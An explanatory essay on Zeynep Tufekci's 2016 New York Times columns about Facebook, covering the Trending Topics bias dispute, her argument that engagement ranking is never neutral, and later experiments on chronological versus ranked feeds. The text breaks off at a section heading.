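# Zeynep Tufekci's 2016 columns on Facebook, trending topics and election misinformation

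## The trending-topics dispute of 2016

In 2016 Zeynep Tufekci, a contributing opinion writer for The New York Times, wrote two columns for the newspaper about Facebook. In "The Real Bias Built In at Facebook", published on 19 May, she argued that software for ranking posts is never neutral. In "Mark Zuckerberg Is in Denial", published on 15 November, a week after the US presidential election, she held the company responsible for the false election news that it spread. Tufekci had been a programmer before she became a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, where she studied social movements and their use of the internet.

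The May column came out ten days into a public dispute about Trending Topics, a list of popular news subjects that Facebook showed from 2014 to 2018. Contract workers, whom Facebook called curators, checked and described the items and sometimes selected them. Some former curators said their team had kept conservative news off the list. Facebook denied this and investigated itself. Before the end of the summer, it replaced the curators with a more automated system, which promoted a hoax within days.

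### News Feed and Trending Topics

Most of what people read on Facebook reaches them through the News Feed, the main stream of posts, which an algorithm ranks separately for each user. Tufekci explained how this works in *Zeynep Tufekci*, the transcript of her May 2018 interview with the American documentary programme Frontline. A user with 200 friends might have 1,000 posts waiting. The algorithm uses what Facebook knows about that user to estimate which posts will keep them scrolling, because the company makes its money from advertising and profits from time spent on the site. Someone with five minutes to spare sees the top ten or twenty posts and never comes across a post ranked 1,993rd, although it is still on Facebook.

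Trending Topics was a far smaller feature. It appeared in the right-hand column on a computer, and phone users had to tap the search box to find it. Facebook wrote in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017) that the feature was meant to help people discover topics being discussed on the site that they might not otherwise see in their News Feed.

The dispute came to centre on how topics reached the list. Facebook's vice president of global operations, Justin Osofsky, gave the company's fullest public account of the process in *Information About Trending Topics* (Osofsky, 2016). According to Osofsky, an algorithm looked for subjects with many mentions and a sharp recent rise in mentions, and a second program scanned the headlines of outside news sites for breaking stories. Curators then checked that each topic in the resulting queue belonged to a current real-world event (#lunch, for example,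 surges every day but is not news). They added a category label and wrote a short description, which at least three outlets from a list of more than a thousand had to corroborate. If most or all of ten major news organisations were covering the story, the curator could give it a higher "importance level", which made users more likely to see it. Software then tailored the list to each user by location, by the pages they had liked and by their reactions to earlier topics.

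The curators had two tools with unfortunate names, "blacklisting" and "injecting". Blacklisting a topic meant taking it out of the queue, usually for a day. According to Osofsky, reviewers rejected about 40% of topics, mostly as noise such as "braised" or "#sale". Injecting a topic meant adding one that the software had missed or mislabelled. For example, a curator entered "#Odile" for a hurricane that the algorithm had registered only as "Baja" and "Cabo".

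### The Gizmodo report

On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published the accounts of several former curators. They claimed that members of the team had routinely left out stories popular with conservative users. They also claimed that curators had been told to inject stories that were not trending.

Gizmodo acknowledged the limits of its evidence. Its sources were anonymous, other former curators denied having suppressed conservative news, and the site had no evidence that Facebook's management had ordered anyone to do so. The charge of suppression therefore rested on what a few contract workers remembered of their colleagues' choices, but the headline was bolder. Someone who worked on the story later recalled, in a piece on the website of the liberal campaign group Media Matters, having rejected a sober version, "Former Facebook Workers Say They Used Editorial Judgment", because the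 site might have lost the traffic that a link from the conservative Drudge Report brings.

John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the next day. He asked for, among other things, every story that curators had removed or injected since January 2014. The letter's questions appear in the committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations*.

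Thune's version of the conservative complaint was stronger than the one on talk shows because it did not depend on proof of a plot. He accepted that private companies may hold and promote political views. In a passage of his letter quoted in eWeek's *Facebook to Thune* (2016), he objected that Facebook "misleads the public" if it presents a list as the work of an objective algorithm while people filter it by viewpoint. Readers of an openly partisan newspaper can allow for its slant, but Facebook users had no reason to do so, since the company's help page described the list as topics that had "recently become popular on Facebook".

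Conservative stories could also lose out without any curator intending it. The Baron reported the view of Jay Rosen, a professor of journalism at New York University, who thought the curators had stuck to what major news organisations were already reporting because they had no authority inside the company and wanted to avoid embarrassing mistakes. A story that appeared only on right-wing blogs might then be left out through "bureaucracy more than bias".

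### Facebook's defence

Tom Stocky, the Facebook vice president in charge of search, responded within a day or so of the report. He said that an algorithm first surfaced the topics and that reviewers then checked them under guidelines that forbade political discrimination. He flatly denied that Facebook injected stories, saying "we do not insert stories artificially into trending topics".

On Thursday of the same week, 12 May, The Guardian published the curators' leaked guidelines, which undermined that part of the defence. Facebook then released a 28-page version itself. The guidelines distinguished "organic" topics, which Facebook users were talking about more than usual, from "external" ones, which came from the headlines of news sites. Gizmodo's *Facebook Admits Its Trending Section Includes Topics Not Actually Trending on Facebook* compared this with Stocky's statement and found the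 two inconsistent. One former curator told the site that external topics were meant to push more hard news to users.

On political bias, however, the leak helped Facebook. Fisher (2016), writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, found no instruction in the documents to favour or bury any political viewpoint. They described an ordinary newsroom, with a style guide and an editorial hierarchy. So the claim about injection was largely right, although curators and the company disagreed about how innocent the practice was. The claim about suppression still rested on the word of a few unnamed people. Neither the leak nor Facebook's release dealt with the larger part of the site. MPR News' *Amid allegations of bias, Facebook explains how 'Trending Topics' works* (2016) pointed out that the guidelines left out the inner workings of the Trending algorithm and did not cover how Facebook chose posts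 for the News Feed. Tufekci's column took up the News Feed omission a week later.

Zuckerberg invited more than a dozen prominent conservatives to Facebook's headquarters on 18 May. In a post afterwards, which Fortune (2016) quoted, he acknowledged that many conservatives suspected the site of political bias and said the aim had been to hear their concerns in person and talk about "how we can build trust".

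Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, formally answered the Senate on 23 May in a twelve-page letter. His public summary, *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*, reported "no evidence of systematic political bias" and said that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates". According to eWeek, the comparison covered 3,000 reviewer decisions, and its one clear pattern was that curators more often boosted topics that were popular across the political spectrum. The Hill's *Facebook* reported that investigators examined the logs of over 600 decisions about subjects mentioned in the press reports, read some of the messages between the reviewers involved, and interviewed every current reviewer and copy editor and some former ones. Nobody they spoke to had been aware of ideological bias. Gizmodo's sources had said that news about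 Ted Cruz, Rand Paul, Mitt Romney and Scott Walker went missing. Stretch replied that each of these Republicans had trended dozens of times, according to VOA News' *US Senator*.

This is reasonable evidence against wholesale suppression. It is weaker evidence about individual cases, because a handful of politically motivated rejections would hardly change an average over 3,000 decisions, and because Facebook was examining its own staff with its own data. Stretch conceded that the investigation could not exclude "isolated improper actions or unintentional bias". The letter also supports Rosen's guess. Until July 2015, curators could not accept a topic unless the first twelve posts about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. Stretch admitted that the rule may have delayed or kept out topics that the major news organisations were not covering.

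Thune said he was broadly satisfied and wanted no regulation. But he also said, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations*, that the system had "relied on human judgment, and not just an automated process, more than previously acknowledged". Thune had asked whether Facebook's description of the list matched its practice, and until that month it had not.

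### Automation and the Megyn Kelly story

Stretch announced refresher training, closer supervision and an end to curators' use of lists of outside news organisations to find topics, validate them or judge their importance. Facebook dropped both the list of a thousand outlets and the top ten. This addressed the complaint that the lists favoured the mainstream press, but it also removed the rule that three established outlets must back up a description, which a made-up story would have had trouble meeting.

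Facebook made a bigger change on Friday 26 August. Its announcement, *Search FYI*, said that nobody would write topic descriptions any more. Users would see only a topic, such as "#PhelpsFace" or "NASA", and the number of people talking about it, and software would pick a news article and pull an excerpt from it. Facebook said it had always hoped to do this, because hand-written summaries could not keep up with a worldwide service, but was moving sooner because of the feedback earlier in the year. The change also meant that its staff would make "fewer individual decisions about topics".

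According to Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*, the curators learned at four o'clock that afternoon that they had lost their jobs and had to leave the building by five. Reports differ on how many lost their jobs. Quartz reported 15 to 18, Gizmodo's *Facebook's Trending News Is A Total Mess* reported 15 or more, and Lichterman (2016), at Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism, reported 26.

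A new team at Facebook still had to accept each topic before it appeared, though popular accounts often say that the company handed the list over to machines. Most of the dismissed contractors were professional journalists, whereas the new team had "an emphasis on operations and technical skillsets", a spokeswoman told Slate (2016). A dismissed contractor who had seen tests of the new version told the magazine that reviewers could only approve or refuse a topic and could no longer replace a dubious source with a better one.

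Over the weekend the new team approved a topic about Megyn Kelly, then an anchor at the conservative channel Fox News. The article behind it, from a site called Ending the Fed, claimed that Fox had fired Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate for president. None of this was true. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the story stayed prominent on the list for several hours on Monday 29 August, and Slate estimated that millions of people probably saw it. Facebook apologised and explained that the topic had met the conditions for acceptance because there were enough relevant articles and posts about it. A false story could therefore be accepted if enough people shared it. Another topic that weekend, #McChicken, led to stories about a video of a man's sexual use of a sandwich. According to Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned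 after blunder* (2016), the company saw nothing to correct in that case because the video reflected a real event.

Three of the dismissed contractors told Slate, separately and anonymously, that the software had never been ready to work without them. One called it "half-baked quiche". Another estimated that the team had rejected four or five topics for each one it published, and the third that about 20 in every 50 suggestions matched a real news event. Both estimates imply that a larger share of the queue was unusable than the 40% Osofsky had given in May. The contractors had just lost their jobs and were giving figures from memory, but later events gave their account some support. The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* described a log of every story that trended on four accounts during working days from 31 August to 22 September.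 Five were indisputably fake and three more were profoundly inaccurate. The newspaper had kept no such log while the curators were in place, so the count cannot show how much worse the list had become, but it does show that the Kelly story was not a one-off.

In January 2017 Facebook stopped personalising trending topics, so everyone in a region saw the same ones. It removed the feature in June 2018. Hardiman, writing for the company in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, explained that users had found it less and less useful, that it had run in only five countries and that it had brought publishers less than 1.5% of their clicks on average. The dispute that occupied senators, journalists and Facebook's own lawyers for much of May 2016 concerned a very small part of how news travelled on the site.

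Tufekci nonetheless thought the episode had done harm. Looking back in the Frontline interview, she said having a few human moderators to assure quality was "a good thing", and she blamed the backlash on Facebook's failure to disclose them. Facebook responded to the backlash by leaving everything alone, at a time when she was seeing a jump in false stories on the site. Nearly a dozen current and former employees similarly told WIRED, in a 2018 article quoted by Uproxx, that the most important consequence of the controversy was a new wariness about taking action. Tufekci's guess, she told the interviewer, was that Facebook's leaders, like almost everyone else, expected Clinton to win and meant to let the election pass before they dealt with the problem, if they dealt with it at all.

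## Tufekci's argument that ranking is never neutral

Facebook and its conservative critics disagreed about what the curators had done to the Trending list, but both assumed that the software's raw output was unbiased unless people interfered with it. Tufekci disputed that assumption in her May column. A writer in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, summarized her as arguing that Facebook's key bias was towards whatever keeps people on the site and had little to do with political liberalism.

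The fullest published account of the column is Smart People I Know's *The Real Bias Built in at Facebook*, a hostile blog post that borrows the column's title and disputes it passage by passage. In the passages it reproduces, Tufekci wrote that ranking software mostly optimises for "parameters the company chooses". Facebook's goal was to keep the site friendly to advertisers and to get as much engagement as possible, meaning likes, comments, shares and other measurable reactions. She thought the bias came from that goal much more than from programmers' private opinions. Facebook's staff could therefore be liberal while the site spread conservative ideas, conspiracy theories and hoaxes to large audiences, along with baby pictures and serious news. She observed that Donald Trump was doing better on Facebook than any other candidate. If she was right, users had no reason to think a topic was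 chosen neutrally just because an algorithm had chosen it.

Nine days before the column, the technology analyst Ben Thompson made a similar criticism in Stratechery's *The Real Problem With Facebook and the News*. He wrote that the News Feed was arguably doing more harm to politics than any biased editor could, because it gave people more of what they already agreed with. Thompson's argument depends on that effect being real and large, unlike Tufekci's objection to the claim of neutrality itself.

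### From "no right answer" to a chosen goal

Tufekci explained her reasoning at more length in a TED talk the same year, transcribed in Amara's *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*. She began by asking whether a feed should show a user another baby picture, a sullen note from an acquaintance, or an important but difficult news item, and said there was "no right answer."

Engineers who build bridges and aircraft have laws of nature to guide them and a test that everybody accepts, such as whether the bridge stands. A feed has no such test, because a user who never sees an important post does not know that anything went wrong, and reasonable people could disagree about whether anything did.

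Software still has to sort the posts by something, so someone has to choose a goal, and Facebook chose engagement. Tufekci's argument depends on this step. In the Frontline interview she compared the News Feed to a newsroom in which nobody picks the stories but programmers decide "what to optimize for". A company that wanted its users to be well informed about their town, for example, could put the same thousand posts in a very different order.

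Facebook's own statements support her argument. About six weeks after the column, Mosseri (2016), the executive in charge of News Feed, published a list of the feed's values in *Building a Better News Feed for You*. Posts from friends and family came first, followed by posts that inform and posts that entertain. Mosseri also wrote "We don't favor specific kinds of sources — or ideas", and explained that matching people with stories they like was both right and "good for our business", since they then spend more time on the feed. In an interview in the magazine Worth, he said that deciding what counts as interesting is "where values come in". Ranking a sister's photographs above a news report is a decision about what matters, even though it may well be what most users want.

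Another Facebook manager, Will Cathcart, offered a simpler defence. According to Fortune's *Facebook and the News*, he said that the company only wanted to "give users what they want" and could not judge newsworthiness for a billion people. But Tufekci wrote in the column, in a passage that The New Atlantis quoted, that what people see also depends on what the companies want from them.

In the talk, Tufekci simplified the goal by reducing engagement to likes, shares and comments, but by 2016 Facebook was measuring more than that. An article quoted by Carrigan (2016), in *the rise of human centred data science at facebook*, described how Cathcart had started to record how long people spent reading a story after clicking on it. Mosseri wrote that the company also tried to show fewer posts that users found misleading or sensational. These refinements make the feed less crude than she described,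 but they are also further decisions by Facebook about what to count, which is what she said ranking consists of.

The last step in Tufekci's argument concerns machine learning. Programmers used to write exact instructions, but a learning system finds its own patterns in large amounts of data, and in her words, "we don't really understand what the system learned". Her example was a hiring program that might screen out people who are likely to become depressed in a few years, although no line of its code mentions depression and its results look balanced by sex. Similarly, Facebook's engineers could see that a change had raised engagement without being able to explain why a particular post had dropped in the ranking.

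### The feedback loop

The effect of ranking by engagement compounds, because a post that draws reactions is shown to more people, who can then react too. Suppose two posts start with 1,000 viewers each, and every reaction brings 12 new viewers. These numbers are invented, and real rankings weigh many more things. If one viewer in ten reacts to a video of a friend's stunt, the first 1,000 viewers produce 100 reactions and an audience of 1,200, who produce 120 reactions and an audience of 1,440. If only one viewer in fifty reacts to a grim news report, its first 1,000 viewers produce 20 reactions and an audience of 240, and the next audience is about 58. Viewers were five times as likely to react to the video, but after two rounds its audience is 25 times as large.

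Each round multiplies a post's audience by 12 times its reaction rate, a factor of 1.2 for the video and 0.24 for the report. The audience grows if the rate is above one in twelve, or about 8.3%, and shrinks if it is below, so two posts of almost equal appeal can fare very differently. The calculation doesn't account for whether viewers thought the report was important. If Facebook also counted a long pause over a post as a reaction, and another 8% of the report's viewers paused without clicking, the report would spread as fast as the video.

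Tufekci called the downward half of this loop a spiral of silence. In the best-known case, she thought she had watched it happen.

### Ferguson and the Ice Bucket Challenge

On 9 August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a black teenager. Protests followed. On the evening of 13 August police faced the crowd with armoured vehicles and snipers, and arrested two reporters who were charging their phones in a McDonald's. Tufekci followed these events on Twitter, which then showed posts newest first. On Facebook she saw friends tipping ice water over their heads for the Ice Bucket Challenge, which raised money for research into the nerve disease ALS.

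In *How News Flows on Social Media*, an excerpt from her 2017 book *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci attributed the difference to the signals Facebook collected. Few people want to click "Like" under news of a teenager's death, and until 2016 Facebook offered no other one-click reaction. The challenge produced videos, which Facebook ranked higher, and each participant tagged friends to go next. She added that the programmers' own sympathies did not affect the result.

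She claimed less at the time than in her later accounts. She published an essay on Medium the next day, and The New Atlantis quoted its central passage. On the first night, she found "Nada, zip, nada" about Ferguson on Facebook. By morning the subject "very heavily dominated" her feed, and many of the posts seemed to date from the night before. She guessed that the ranking had lifted them as more people engaged with them. She could not be sure the story would ever have got through on Facebook without Twitter.

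Tufekci does not mention the next morning in her TED talk, the book excerpt or the 2018 Frontline interview. In the column, according to Smart People I Know, she wrote that the algorithm had "largely buried" the news. In the talk she said that Ferguson was nowhere on her Facebook, that she had turned off the ranking and found her friends discussing it, and that her research showed the problem was widespread. In the interview she said the algorithm was "effectively suppressing and censoring" the story. She wrote in the book excerpt that a live video from Ferguson had about 40,000 viewers, a tenth of CNN's nightly average, but in the interview she said it had 400,000, as many as CNN, which may be a slip of the tongue. The essay deserves more trust than these later accounts because she wrote it within hours.

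If Tufekci's friends were posting about Ferguson, as both the chronological view and the times on the posts indicated, the ranking must have put other things first in her feed. But her feed cannot show how many other users had the same experience, how long it lasted for them, or whether a shortage of likes was the cause. Her test was also imperfect, because Facebook kept switching her back to the ranked view. Poynter's *On the Facebookification of Twitter and the Twitterfication of Facebook* reported that the journalist Anthony De Rosa also complained, calling Facebook "virtually useless" for following Ferguson. However, people who follow breaking news for a living are hardly typical Facebook users.

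The most detailed figures came from SimpleReach, an analytics company that worked with about 1,000 publishers. Digiday's *Why Facebook is for ice buckets, Twitter is for Ferguson* reported that the average Ferguson story brought 256 referrals from Facebook, against 2,106 for the average ice bucket story, a gap of about eight to one. The gap in likes, shares and comments was much smaller, at 518 for Ferguson and 796 for the ice bucket challenge, which fits poorly with the idea that people would not react to Ferguson. A referral normally means that someone clicked through to the publisher's site, so the eightfold gap reflects both what Facebook displayed and what users chose to open. The figures also leave out home-made videos, which were most of the challenge's appeal.

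The media researcher Ethan Zuckerman examined the same data in *Self-segregation on social networks and the implications for the Ferguson, MO story* (2014). He took a referral to mean an appearance on a user's screen, which Digiday's article does not support. He pointed out that the two subjects each had about 3.5 million referrals because publishers had put out some eight times as many stories about Ferguson, and he thought this hardly looked like censorship. He also suggested causes outside the software. Many white Americans had few or no black friends, so perhaps few people in their networks were sharing the story. And in one study, people were half as likely to raise a controversial subject on social media as face to face. These causes could explain many users' feeds, though not Tufekci's own. Pew Research Center's *Where was Ferguson in my Facebook feed?* (2014) also attributed the pattern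 to a mixture of the platforms' designs and users' behaviour, in proportions that nobody outside Facebook could work out. Most users came to the site for friends and family, and of those who got news there, only 34% followed a journalist or news organisation.

Ferguson was not invisible on Facebook for long. The company's list of the most discussed topics of 2014 in the United States, reproduced in CBS News' *Facebook's most talked-about topics of 2014*, ranked the Ice Bucket Challenge second and Michael Brown fifth. The list counts what people posted and reacted to over the whole year, so it cannot establish what their feeds showed in mid-August. Data from the sharing service ShareThis are more suggestive about timing. Across nine events, including Ferguson and the challenge, 71% of sharing took place on Facebook and 21% on Twitter, but Twitter activity tripled within two or three days of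 an event, according to MarTech's *Facebook Dominates Social Sharing Of Major Events*. That pattern fits Tufekci's essay, which describes Ferguson arriving late on Facebook, better than her column, which describes it as buried there.

Tufekci found some support for her argument in the Trending document that Facebook released in May 2016. It compared trends from August 2014, and by her reading it showed ice bucket posts dominating the feed while Ferguson lagged behind. Such a comparison cannot separate the effect of ranking from users' interests. To do that, researchers need experiments that change the feed for some people but not others.

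Former Facebook staff said in a Guardian report, quoted by Fisher, that complaints about Ferguson's absence from the Trending list had convinced the company that people had better news judgement than its algorithm, at least for that feature. Facebook had given the curators whom conservatives accused in 2016 some of their discretion because of this failure, which Tufekci had written about.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

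Much of the disagreement came from people using the word "neutral" in three senses. It can mean that a feed treats political parties evenly, that no employee picks its items, or that its design involves no value choices and so does not favor one kind of post over another.

Facebook's defence rested on Stretch's finding that reviewers approved conservative and liberal topics at nearly the same rate, and on Stocky's statement that an algorithm surfaced the topics. Splinter's *The real 'news curators' at Facebook are the engineers* identified the assumption behind this defence, that people edit ideologically and software does not. Tufekci could have accepted everything that Stretch and Stocky said about the curators, because her argument was about the value choices in ranking. Software could give both parties exactly equal reach, with no employee involved, and place angry posts above calm ones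 because anger attracts comments. Somebody would still have decided to rank posts by the comments they attract.

The same holds for a simple list of popular subjects. Whoever writes the program has to decide whether to count the words people use most or the posts they share most, whether to include posts in Spanish, and what to do when a white supremacist's post becomes popular. An essay in The New Republic put these questions to Facebook in 2016.

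Political even-handedness also matters. A writer for the American Civil Liberties Union thought that Facebook had the same legal right as a newspaper to take sides, but that bias is more worrying in a company that hosts other people's conversations. An audit of how the feed treats the two parties could address that worry, but it would not answer Tufekci's objection.

The blogger at Smart People I Know offered a rival account, arguing that the software is neutral because it responds to users' reactions rather than to the content. In this account, the bias comes from the data, so if people post cat pictures and stupid remarks by politicians, the feed fills up with them. Users' tastes certainly account for much of what the feed shows. But the data also depend on which buttons Facebook provides and how much weight each one carries, and in 2014 it had a thumbs-up button but no button for expressing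 grief.

Jay Rosen had already objected to a version of this defence. Greg Marra, the engineer who led the News Feed team, told The New York Times in 2014 that "We try to explicitly view ourselves as not editors" and called the user the best decider. In PressThink's *Facebook's phony claim that "you're in charge"* (2014), Rosen agreed that Marra's team did not choose the day's top stories as a front-page editor would, but he did not accept that this gave the power to users, who could like, hide and unfollow but could not see how Facebook used those signals.

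### Objections and Tufekci's reply

If no ranking is neutral, neither is a chronological feed. It favours people who post often, since an account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much room as one that posts once, and it favours those who post when their readers are awake. This is awkward for Tufekci, who in the TED talk compared Facebook unfavourably with her "algorithmically unfiltered" Twitter feed. She knew that Twitter also filtered content. Her 2014 essay, as Nieman Lab quoted it, explained that Ferguson had not trended nationally there, almost certainly because Twitter's trending software favoured sudden spikes and the story had been building for days.

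The difficulty extends to the word "amplification", the extra audience that a post gets from ranking, because that extra has to be measured against a baseline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* uses the exposure that a platform's basic hosting or transmission would give. This definition is workable, but a post that gains from ranking by engagement gains only relative to some other order, which also favours some posts. A chronological feed is not neutral either, but it is a good yardstick because anyone can state and check its rule.

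The blogger had two complaints about Tufekci's technical claims. The first was that she used "algorithm" loosely, since Facebook runs a great deal of software containing many algorithms. This is fair, but her argument still holds if "software" replaces the word throughout. The second, stronger complaint concerned her claim that such programs explore questions with no right answer, so there is no straightforward way to correct them. The blogger replied that Google and Facebook constantly test whether their results are relevant, and earn their money by getting it right. Tufekci did overstate the point, because engineers can measure whether a change brings them closer to their goal, but they can't use those tests to determine whether the goal is right. Facebook would count a feed that keeps people scrolling for an extra ten minutes as a success, though a user who regrets that time may reasonably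 disagree.

One objection is that a charge that applies to every possible ranking does not single out Facebook. Tufekci largely agreed. The problem "isn't about Facebook per se", she wrote in the 2014 essay, in a line that Nieman Lab quoted, and she conceded in the column that newspapers chase audiences and advertisers too. But she replied, in the passage that The New Atlantis reproduced, that readers know a newspaper is not neutral, and that media critics and public editors hold it to account. She argued that Facebook should begin by dropping the pretence of neutrality. On this reading, the charge is much narrower: Facebook made value choices for more than a billion people while denying that it made any, and Mosseri's list of values partly corrected that. In PressThink's *Facebook backs off on the View from Nowhere* (2016), Rosen welcomed the list as a start but complained that it left out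 the aim of keeping people on the platform. That was a little harsh, given the sentence about business, although Mosseri presented time on the site as a welcome result of serving users.

Tufekci wanted outside scrutiny as well as candour. In the TED talk she called for audits and described one by the investigative newsroom ProPublica of a program that courts used to predict reoffending. The program's maker would not let anyone challenge the algorithm in open court, so ProPublica worked from public data. It found that the program wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Tufekci also said that audits do not solve every problem, and gave the News Feed as an example. ProPublica could check the predictions against who later committed crimes, whereas no later event shows which post a user should have seen. An audit of a feed can establish what the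 ranking promotes and for whom, but people would still have to argue about whether they wanted that.

Tufekci recalled that when Turkish television ignored the Gezi Park protests in 2013, viewers could tell, and crowds marched to the stations to demand coverage. A personalised Facebook feed appears only on its owner's screen, so omissions are harder for the public to spot. The blogger at Smart People I Know warned that publishing too much detail about Google's ranking would help bad sites to cheat it, and the same would apply to Facebook. That risk is a stronger reason to keep the formula from the public than from auditors. Without access for auditors, as Tufekci wrote in the book, most of what was known about Facebook's influence came from research that the company had chosen to allow.

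## What experiments on feeds have found

By the time of the May column, that company-approved research included three well-known studies. Bond and colleagues' *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, published in Nature in 2012, tested a message about voting, so it has little bearing on the order of posts. In the second study, from 2014, Facebook employees and academics removed emotionally positive posts from some users' feeds and emotionally negative ones from others'. The language of the users' own posts shifted to match what they were seeing, according to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*. Critics objected strongly that the users had not known about the experiment or agreed to it.

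The third study, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), measured the News Feed directly. For users who had declared themselves liberal or conservative, stories from the other political side made up 29.5% of the hard news their friends shared, 28.5% of the hard news they saw and 24.9% of the hard news they clicked on. The researchers, who worked for Facebook, concluded that people's choice of friends and of what to click mattered more than the feed's ranking.

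Tufekci conceded in the title of *How Facebook's Algorithm Suppresses Content Diversity (Modestly)* (2015) that the effect was small. But in an essay on Noema magazine's website, she rejected comparing it with the effect of users' own choices. For liberals, the ranking removed about one in 13 opposing stories. She likened this to a washing-machine company finding that its machines destroyed one garment in 13, then pointing out that customers don't look after their clothes either. She also complained that the sample covered only the 4% of users who stated their politics, read hard news on the site and logged on regularly.

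Facebook's own figures partly support Tufekci. Liberals were 8% less likely to see an opposing story shared by friends than an agreeable one, and 6% less likely to click on it once they saw it. For conservatives the figures were 5% and 17%. Ranking therefore mattered at least as much as clicking for liberals, but much less than clicking for conservatives. However, the study compared political stories only with one another, so it did not measure whether baby pictures were displacing hard news of any kind, which was Tufekci's larger complaint.

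### The 2020 election experiment

Facebook allowed a stronger test during the 2020 US presidential election by letting outside academics change real users' feeds. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, led the experiment on ranking, which *Science* published in 2023. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users consented to take part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed and left the others with the ranked one.

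Facebook's chronological feed contained 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed, according to Kelly in *Chronological feeds won’t fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests*. Iyer (2023) reported in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the chronological feed also contained little more than half as much uncivil content. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the site, which suggests that the ranking kept users there longer, as Facebook had designed it to do.

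The researchers found no significant difference in how far apart people were on the issues, how much they disliked the other party, how much they knew about politics or whether they voted. Two companion experiments had similar results. In one, the researchers removed all reshared posts, which reduced political news and content from untrustworthy sources but did not change polarization. Those users knew less about the news, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. In the other, the researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

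Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, Facebook's parent company, cited the results as further evidence that Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization. Talia Stroud, one of the two academics who led the project, told The Wall Street Journal that this was "not the statement we would make", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. She had good reason to object, because three months may be too short a time to change political attitudes, and people also get their politics from television and elsewhere. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking had already influenced which posts those friends passed on. Political news also made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook, so the experimenters had little political news to vary.

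The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called the studies rigorous. But he concluded that "independence by permission is not independent at all", because Meta held the data and could limit what the academics studied.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. The ranked feed that Guess's team used for comparison was therefore not the ordinary one. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% over this period. Guess's team had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but had not reported the emergency changes.

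For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. If the emergency measures removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts that the ranked feed would otherwise have contained, a rough calculation puts the number under ordinary ranking at about 78. That is still fewer than in the chronological feed, but by 22 posts rather than 41. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the measures covered only part of the experiment, so the true correction could be larger or smaller. The correction affects the finding about the supply of unreliable news more than the finding about attitudes. If the measures did cause the fall, they also support Tufekci's view of ranking as a set of company decisions, because Facebook chose to make changes that cut unreliable news by about a quarter.

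### What engagement ranking promotes

Researchers have since learned more from Twitter, now called X, which they could study without the company's cooperation. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American users in February 2023. One held the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users answered questions about every tweet, in random order and without being told which feed it came from.

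The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. Readers also felt somewhat worse about the opposing party after the ranked tweets (0.17 standard deviations). Readers reported these reactions to single tweets moments after reading them, and the reactions may not have lasted.

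The same survey tested Will Cathcart's defence that Facebook only wanted to give users what they want. It asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. They rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, but rated the ranked political tweets lower. At least on politics, users were engaging with tweets they said they would rather not see.

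When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less hostile. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A company that ranked posts by survey answers instead of clicks would be replacing one value choice with another, as one would expect from Tufekci's argument.

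Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made a similar but larger comparison in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, as part of an experiment in the summer of 2023. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
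| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

In the top two rows, news organisations lost more than half of their share and entertainment gained, which is close to what Tufekci believed she had seen on Facebook during Ferguson. But X's ranking also raised the share of political posts, whereas Facebook's ranking in 2020 lowered it. Both companies ranked posts largely by predicted engagement, so that goal alone does not determine whether political posts gain or lose share. Figures from X therefore cannot be used as estimates for Facebook. The best evidence that Milli's result applies to Facebook is that Facebook's ranked feed in 2020 also contained more incivility than the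 chronological one.

### Whether ranking changes minds

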